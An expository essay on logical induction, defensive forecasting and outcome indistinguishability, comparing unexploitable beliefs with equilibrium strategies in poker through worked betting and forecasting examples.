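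Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the bettors' computing power. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal mathematical language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if true and nothing if false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.

A trader is a betting strategy that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day as a continuous function of the prices so far. It is efficient if the time needed to work out that function for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

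Some sentences are never proved or disproved, so some shares never pay out. The definition therefore uses the value of a trader's cash and shares under every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the proven ones and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, meaning that the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

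Suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover takes 30 days to prove it, the trader never has more than $15 at risk. After the proof, the trader's guaranteed profit grows by $0.50 a day without limit, so these prices don't form a logical inductor. If the price rose to $1 after 1,000 days, the trader's profit would stop growing at $500. The criterion allows that, because it rules out only unlimited gains.

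A trader can even profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but can't settle which. A trader who has bought ten shares of each, at $0.20 and $0.30, has paid $5 for shares worth at least $10. Repeating this trade forever would exploit the market.

### Building a logical inductor

The construction simulates a market that includes every efficient trader. It has three parts:

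1. **Budgets.** The algorithm makes a list of all efficient traders. For each one, it creates versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
2. **A combined trader.** It adds the trades of all these versions together, giving the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). On day n, it includes only the first n traders on the list. With these weights, the versions can lose at most $2 in total.
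3. **Prices.** It sets the day's prices so that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The gains over all days therefore add up to less than $1.

The third step extends the continuous-stake proof to many sentences at once. It uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous because the traders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm then searches for fractions close enough to these prices to keep the gain below the limit.

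If some efficient trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gain, while the other versions could lose at most $2. The combined trader's gain would therefore be unlimited, which contradicts the limit of $1.

For example, the version of trader 3 with a budget of $5 has a weight of 1/256. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the other versions lose at most $2, so this version gains less than $3 × 256 = $768. For trader 30 with a budget of $10, the same calculation gives about $3.3 trillion. The reasoner's losses to any efficient trader are therefore limited, but the limit can be enormous.

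As in the forecasting game, trades must vary continuously with the price. One sentence that shows why is true exactly when its own price today is below $0.50, which is Dawid's rule stated as a mathematical claim. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50, no price would balance their trades. When their trades vary continuously, the reasoner learns to price such sentences very close to $0.50.

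The converse of the construction also holds. If no efficient trader can exploit a set of prices, a market at those prices can contain all the efficient traders, with a finite total budget, and one extra trader who takes the opposite side of every trade so that supply equals demand. The extra trader loses whatever the others gain. Their gains are limited because none of them can exploit the prices, so the extra trader can continue forever on a finite budget. Every logical inductor therefore has the same prices as some market of this kind, even if it sets them differently.

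### What logical inductors learn

A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists 12 properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and his co-authors designed logical inductors to have two of them: a computer can calculate the prices, and no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten follow from those two.

The reasoner learns to recognise theorems before the prover proves them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer to run as its input n grows. A computer can quickly write down the sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" for each n, but proving it may require running the program for centuries. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1. If it kept falling below $0.95, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least $0.05 and repeat. The trader could gain without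 limit while never risking more than $1.

Logical inductors also learn frequencies when they can't find a better pattern. If no efficient method can predict certain very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches $0.10 for those digits. Once the inductor has had time to work out a digit, the price for that digit goes to $0 or $1.

They are also well calibrated, but when the proportion of true sentences doesn't settle, the theorem guarantees only that the reasoner's record keeps returning close to perfect calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true or all false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit of π is even. The right price for each sentence is $0.50, but each block makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the proportion of true sentences keeps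 swinging between roughly 10% or less and 90% or more.

The answers here come too late. A forecaster who learned each answer before making the next forecast could adjust after the first sentence in a block. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result: if the reasoner can check earlier answers in time, the average difference between prices and outcomes approaches zero.

In the long run, logical inductors also become coherent. The price of each sentence settles, and the final prices obey the laws of probability, because otherwise a trader could keep making Dutch books. On any particular day, though, the prices may be incoherent.

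### The cost

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by brute force while simulating a growing list of traders. It also has no way to focus its computation on a question that someone needs answered.

Even with faster hardware, no program could calculate how long a logical inductor will take to learn its theorems. Suppose a program could calculate a deadline for each sentence and each level of confidence, so that the price of any provable sentence stayed above that level after the deadline. Someone could then find out whether a sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price missed a deadline. Only an unprovable sentence would miss one, and it eventually would because its price settles below $1. This procedure would decide which sentences are provable, which no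 program can do for a theory that can describe computer programs.

The results about learning therefore hold only in the limit as time goes to infinity, so we can't use them to tell how good the prices will be on a particular day, such as day 1,000.

### Tests that can't tell forecasts from reality

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, defines a related standard that has a definite error limit and uses a tester instead of a bettor. Suppose a program predicts the chance that each person in a population will develop a disease. The tester sees a random person paired with either the real outcome or a fake one drawn using the program's predicted probability for that person, then accepts or rejects the pair. The program passes if, for every tester in a chosen class, the probabilities of accepting a real pair and a fake pair differ by at most ε.

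For instance, suppose half the population is young with a 10% chance of disease, and half is old with a 50% chance. A program predicts 30% for everyone. A tester who looks only at whether the person is ill can't tell real outcomes from fake ones, because 30% are ill either way. But a tester who accepts only people who are old and ill accepts 25% of real pairs and 15% of fake ones. These rates differ by 0.10, so the program fails if ε is smaller than that.

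A bettor could profit from the same mistake by buying a ticket at $0.30 on every old person. Each ticket pays $0.50 on average, so the bettor makes $0.20 per old person, or $0.10 averaged over the whole population. This matches the tester's advantage of 0.10. In general, a bettor can turn a test into a bet by setting the stake to the difference between the test's result when y = 1 and its result when y = 0.

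The original definition has four versions, which give testers different kinds of access to the program. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains that some extensions also let testers see several people at once.

Perdomo and Recht prove that defensive forecasting meets a version of this standard for forecasts made one at a time. In the disease example, the designer could use one feature for young people and another for old people. After 10,000 forecasts, the average result of the "old and ill" test on the real outcomes would be within 1/√10,000 = 0.01 of the result the forecasts predict. This guarantee holds even if the outcomes follow no stable pattern, whereas the original definition assumes a fixed population and fixed chances of disease.

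The guarantee covers only the tests in the class, just as a guarantee against a set of opponents in a game covers only those opponents. If old smokers fall ill more often than other old people, a forecaster with only the two age features may still give both groups the same probability of illness. A tester who knows who smokes could then tell real outcomes from fake ones, and a bettor with the same information could profit.

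## Where does the comparison between poker and belief fail?

A poker player who can't work out how an opponent plays can still follow a strategy that no opponent can beat. Similarly, a reasoner can set probabilities that no bettor in a large class can exploit, even without being able to list every way the world might be. The analogy suggests that if equilibrium play is a good standard for someone who doesn't understand their opponent, unexploitability should be a good standard for someone who doesn't understand the world.

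The two fields share some mathematics. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) describes a game in which Forecaster names probabilities, Sceptic bets, and Reality picks the outcomes. He notes that a minimax theorem can be used to prove that Forecaster can stop Sceptic from profiting. But Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction with Dutch book arguments, not with poker. The point-by-point comparison below is therefore an inference from both sets of results, as are any replies not attributed to a named author.

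For the analogy to work, belief would need a guarantee with the same features as the one in two-player poker:

- It doesn't require learning anything about the opponent.
- It limits the average loss per hand.
- It holds even if the opponent knows the strategy, as long as the cards and random choices stay hidden.
- The player can work it out in advance from known rules.
- It covers every possible opponent.
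- It secures a single value, the same for every optimal strategy.
- It protects what the player wants, which is money.

### Ignoring a pattern

An equilibrium player in the bluffing game can ignore an opponent's habit of always calling and still average 0.75, though exploiting the habit would earn 1. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, criticises equilibrium strategies for making no use of data from repeated play against the same opponent.

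A forecaster who ignores a pattern, such as a coin alternating between heads and tails, can lose money on every bet. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why logical inductors learn. Any efficient method of finding a pattern is also a way to exploit prices that don't reflect it.

The difference arises because Vovk's forecasting game has two players besides Forecaster: Reality, who produces the pattern, and Sceptic, who profits from it. In two-player poker, one opponent has both roles and can't profit from the equilibrium player by always calling.

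The comparison works better with no-regret learning in place of equilibrium play. Against someone who always calls, the equilibrium player has an average regret of 0.25, so a no-regret learner would eventually have to stop bluffing, but it would give up very little protection. Suppose a learner uses regret matching to choose between always bluffing and never bluffing, and can calculate, for every hand, what each rule would have earned on average. Over 10,000 hands, it averages at least 0.743 against any opponent, and at least 0.993 against one who always calls.

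External regret compares the learner only with fixed strategies, so the learner could miss a cycle in the opponent's play. A logical inductor, by contrast, has to learn any cycle that an efficient trader could use.

### Small losses forever, or a large loss once

A perfect opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g) from Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em. Poker researchers consider this negligible, but over a billion hands it comes to nearly a million big blinds, and the total keeps growing. In logical induction, the criterion is instead whether total losses stay bounded, so a reasoner who loses $1 million on the first day and nothing afterwards can meet it.

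Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, for example. A comparable poker program might fold its first million hands and then play perfectly. It would lose 750,000 big blinds, but its average loss would approach zero as the match went on.

The criterion also depends on the trader's risk. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares at $0.40, sells them at $0.60, and then does the same with 100 shares, 1,000 shares and so on. When it buys the 1,000 shares, it has made $22 and is risking $400. Its possible losses keep growing, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market, even though it has profited every time. It would count if it never held more than one share. Cepheus's perfect opponent could also lose any amount through bad cards, so Cepheus fails the criterion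 only if we count expected winnings instead of actual ones.

These two ways of counting losses don't reflect a basic difference between poker and belief. A forecaster facing continuous bets can keep the bettor from gaining anything, which is a perfect result by either measure. Vovk credits this result to Leonid Levin. Logical inductors can lose more because they defend against infinitely many traders, whereas a forecaster who defends against a short list of bettors can have a much lower limit on losses.

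Defensive forecasting can also provide a guarantee closer to poker's. Perdomo and Recht's bound of M/√T limits the average error after any number of rounds T, though the total error can still grow like √T.

### What the opponent can see

A poker player can publish a strategy but has to hide the random choices it produces. Suppose a player in the bluffing game tosses a coin before each hand and bluffs with a losing card only on heads, and the opponent sees the coin. On heads, the player will bet with any card, so the opponent calls. On tails, a bet means a winning card, so the opponent folds. The player averages 0.5 in both cases, instead of 0.75 with the coin hidden.

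A forecaster has to show the price before anyone bets, but defensive forecasting and the logical induction algorithm both use the bettors' rules for betting to set that price. The forecaster's safety therefore depends on knowing those rules, whereas a poker player with an unexploitable strategy is safe even if the opponent knows it. This looks like a serious problem for the comparison, since real bettors don't usually reveal their rules in advance.

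Perdomo and Recht's method largely solves it. The forecaster needs a list of features that bettors might use, but doesn't need to know how any bettor will combine them. If a bettor's stake is a fixed weighted sum of the features, their average gain is at most

LM/√T

where L is the length of the list of weights, treated as a vector, and M is the largest possible length of the feature list. If both are 1, the bettor can gain at most 0.001 per round over a million rounds, whatever the weights are.

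Revealing a forecast early can still matter, depending on the test used. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) proves that a forecaster can guarantee "smooth calibration" without randomising, even if the forecasts leak in advance. Nobody can guarantee ordinary calibration under those conditions.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 49.9% chance on half the days, and it rains on all of them. On the other days the forecast is 50.1%, and it never rains. Ordinary calibration treats the two forecasts separately, so each is off by about 50 percentage points. Smooth calibration combines nearby forecasts, so the error almost disappears, because the average forecast is 50% and it rains on half the days.

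Foster and Hart also show that players who use smoothly calibrated forecasts of each other's behaviour can play approximate Nash equilibria in almost every period, even in games with many players. But this result applies when everyone learns this way, and doesn't protect one player from hostile opponents.

If a small change in the forecast can make the bettor's stake jump, the forecaster has to randomise, as a poker player does. Vovk adds a fourth player, Random Number Generator, and lets Forecaster bet on its draws. Forecaster can then keep their capital from falling more than a chosen percentage below Sceptic's, however small that percentage is. If Sceptic becomes very rich, so does Forecaster, and Forecaster's winnings are evidence that the random numbers were bad. A poker player who randomises with a predictable coin has no such bet to offset their losses.

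### Rules and forced bets

The rules of poker list every legal move and every payoff, so a designer can compute a strategy before the match. Nobody can list every question that might come up in the world. But defensive forecasting needs only the rules of the bets, which are simple. A ticket pays $1 or nothing and is priced somewhere in between.

Logical induction can also cover claims outside mathematics. It requires basic claims that can be true or false, a language for combining them with "and", "or" and "not", and a process that gradually reports facts about them. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that the claims could describe the bits in a webcam image. A logical inductor could then learn to predict the image while learning mathematics.

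The questions must still be stated in a language chosen at the start. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers little guidance on how to invent scientific theories. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. A logical inductor finds new patterns by trying every efficient method, which does little to explain how Einstein found his theory.

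A forecaster also has to accept bets at the stated price. Without this rule, unexploitability would be trivial, because the forecaster could refuse every bet and never lose. Forced bets serve the same purpose in poker, where a player could otherwise fold every hand and lose nothing.

People can usually decline a bet, so it isn't obvious why they should care what would happen if they had to accept it. One reply is that decisions work like forced bets. Someone leaving home has to take an umbrella or leave it behind, and either choice can turn out badly. But this decision doesn't require an exact probability. If the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, forecasts of 40% and 90% lead to the same choice.

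### Opponents with more computing power

An exact equilibrium strategy is unexploitable even by an opponent with unlimited computing power, because no calculation can reveal a hidden card. Mathematical facts can be worked out, so a guarantee that mathematical beliefs are unexploitable has to exclude traders with enough computing power to do so.

Logical induction also has to give the reasoner more computing power than the traders. If a program could calculate a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time, an efficient trader could run the same program. Each day, the trader could pick a new sentence that is true exactly when the sentence's price that day is below $0.50. By calculating the price in advance, the trader would know whether the sentence was true. It would buy a share if the price would be below $0.50 and sell one otherwise, gaining at least $0.50 either way.

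The continuity rule doesn't prevent this. The trader decides on the order before looking at the market, so the order doesn't change with the posted price. The trader could limit its risk by waiting for earlier sentences to be settled before trading again, and so repeat the trick forever. A logical inductor therefore can't be as fast as the traders it defends against. But an equilibrium poker strategy, once found, works even against opponents with far more computing power than its designers had.

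A designer can make the reasoner's task easier by choosing a smaller class of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their method would work with traders limited to linear time. The reasoner would learn fewer patterns but could run faster.

The contrast is also smaller in practice, because nobody can check a no-limit hold'em program against every opponent, whereas logical induction has been proved unexploitable by a whole class of opponents.

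The belief guarantee is stronger in one respect. A third player can break the poker guarantee, but a forecaster can defend against the combined stake of several bettors, even if they cooperate.

### Many acceptable beliefs

A two-player zero-sum game can have many optimal strategies, as Kuhn's three-card game does. They all guarantee the same average payoff, called the game's value, so a player who cares only about that guarantee can choose any of them.

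Logical inductors can differ in ways that seem more important. They all eventually agree about sentences that someone could prove or disprove, but they don't have to agree about the rest. For example, no one can prove or disprove Euclid's parallel postulate from the other axioms of geometry. A logical inductor that starts with only those axioms must settle on a probability for the postulate strictly between 0 and 1, but different inductors can settle on different probabilities.

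A trader with $1 can keep the price from going to zero. It spends $0.50 on a share when the price falls below $0.50, $0.25 on another when the price falls below $0.25, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. Each would be worth $1 if the postulate were true, and no proof ever rules that out. A similar strategy keeps the price from rising to $1. But these strategies don't determine whether the price should settle at $0.20 or $0.70.

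This freedom seems harmless for the parallel postulate, since geometry is consistent with or without it, but it is harder to dismiss for questions that have answers. On any particular day, two logical inductors can disagree completely about a provable sentence, because the criterion allows inaccurate probabilities on any finite number of days.

Some hypothetical questions remain a problem even in the long run. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. A proof followed in 1994. Since then, a bet that applies only if the theorem is false can never pay out, so no trader can profit from a reasoner's silly answers about that case. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no guarantee that a logical inductor will answer such questions well.

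The comparison with poker holds up quite well here, because unexploitability doesn't settle every choice in poker either. An equilibrium strategy can respond badly to an opponent's mistake and still be unexploitable, as long as it doesn't give back more than the mistake cost the opponent. Game theorists try to exclude such responses by adding conditions. Ganzfried (2022) proposes observable perfect equilibrium, which assumes that the opponent is playing as rationally as possible given the mistakes the player has seen. He shows that it leads to a different solution in no-limit poker from earlier conditions.

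### Not losing and being right

Poker players want to win money, so a guarantee about money concerns their goal. A reasoner usually wants accurate beliefs, and avoiding losses on bets is only evidence of accuracy.

Unexploitability is harder to fake than calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a forecaster can improve their calibration by giving an 80% probability to statements they know are true. Suppose only 70 of a forecaster's 100 predictions at 80% came true. Adding 50 certain truths at 80% makes the record 120 out of 150, which is perfectly calibrated. But a bettor who knew the added statements were true could buy tickets that pay $1 on each of them for $0.80 and make $0.20 per ticket.

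A trader can profit without knowing what is true. Suppose the reasoner prices a share in a sentence at $0.50 and a share in its double negation, which means the same thing, at $0.30. A trader who buys the cheaper share and sells the other makes $0.20 whether or not the sentence is true. The reasoner can stop this trader by pricing both shares at $0.40, even if the sentence is false.

Better-informed bettors provide a stronger link to accuracy. Suppose the forecaster's probability is p, a bettor's own probability is q, and the bettor stakes q − p. If the outcome y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

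(y − p)² = (y − q)² + 2(q − p)(y − p) − (q − p)²

The left side is the forecaster's squared error, and the first term on the right is the bettor's. The second term is twice the bettor's gain, and the last is never positive. So the forecaster's average squared error exceeds the bettor's by at most twice the bettor's average gain. If the bettor gains an average of no more than 0.005 per round, the forecaster's average squared error is at most 0.01 higher than the bettor's.

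This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if neither of them knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who loses almost nothing to a group of bettors who bet this way must be nearly as accurate as the best of them. Perdomo and Recht use defensive forecasting for the closely related problem of prediction with expert advice.

The result depends on how well the bettors can predict. If none of them can predict an event, the forecaster may have no useful information about it either. A good record also doesn't show that the next forecast will be accurate. Perdomo and Recht give the example of predicting a basketball player's next free throw from their past success rate, which assumes that the player's shooting will stay much the same. An equilibrium poker player needs no such assumption about the opponent, because the guarantee for the next hand depends only on the rules.
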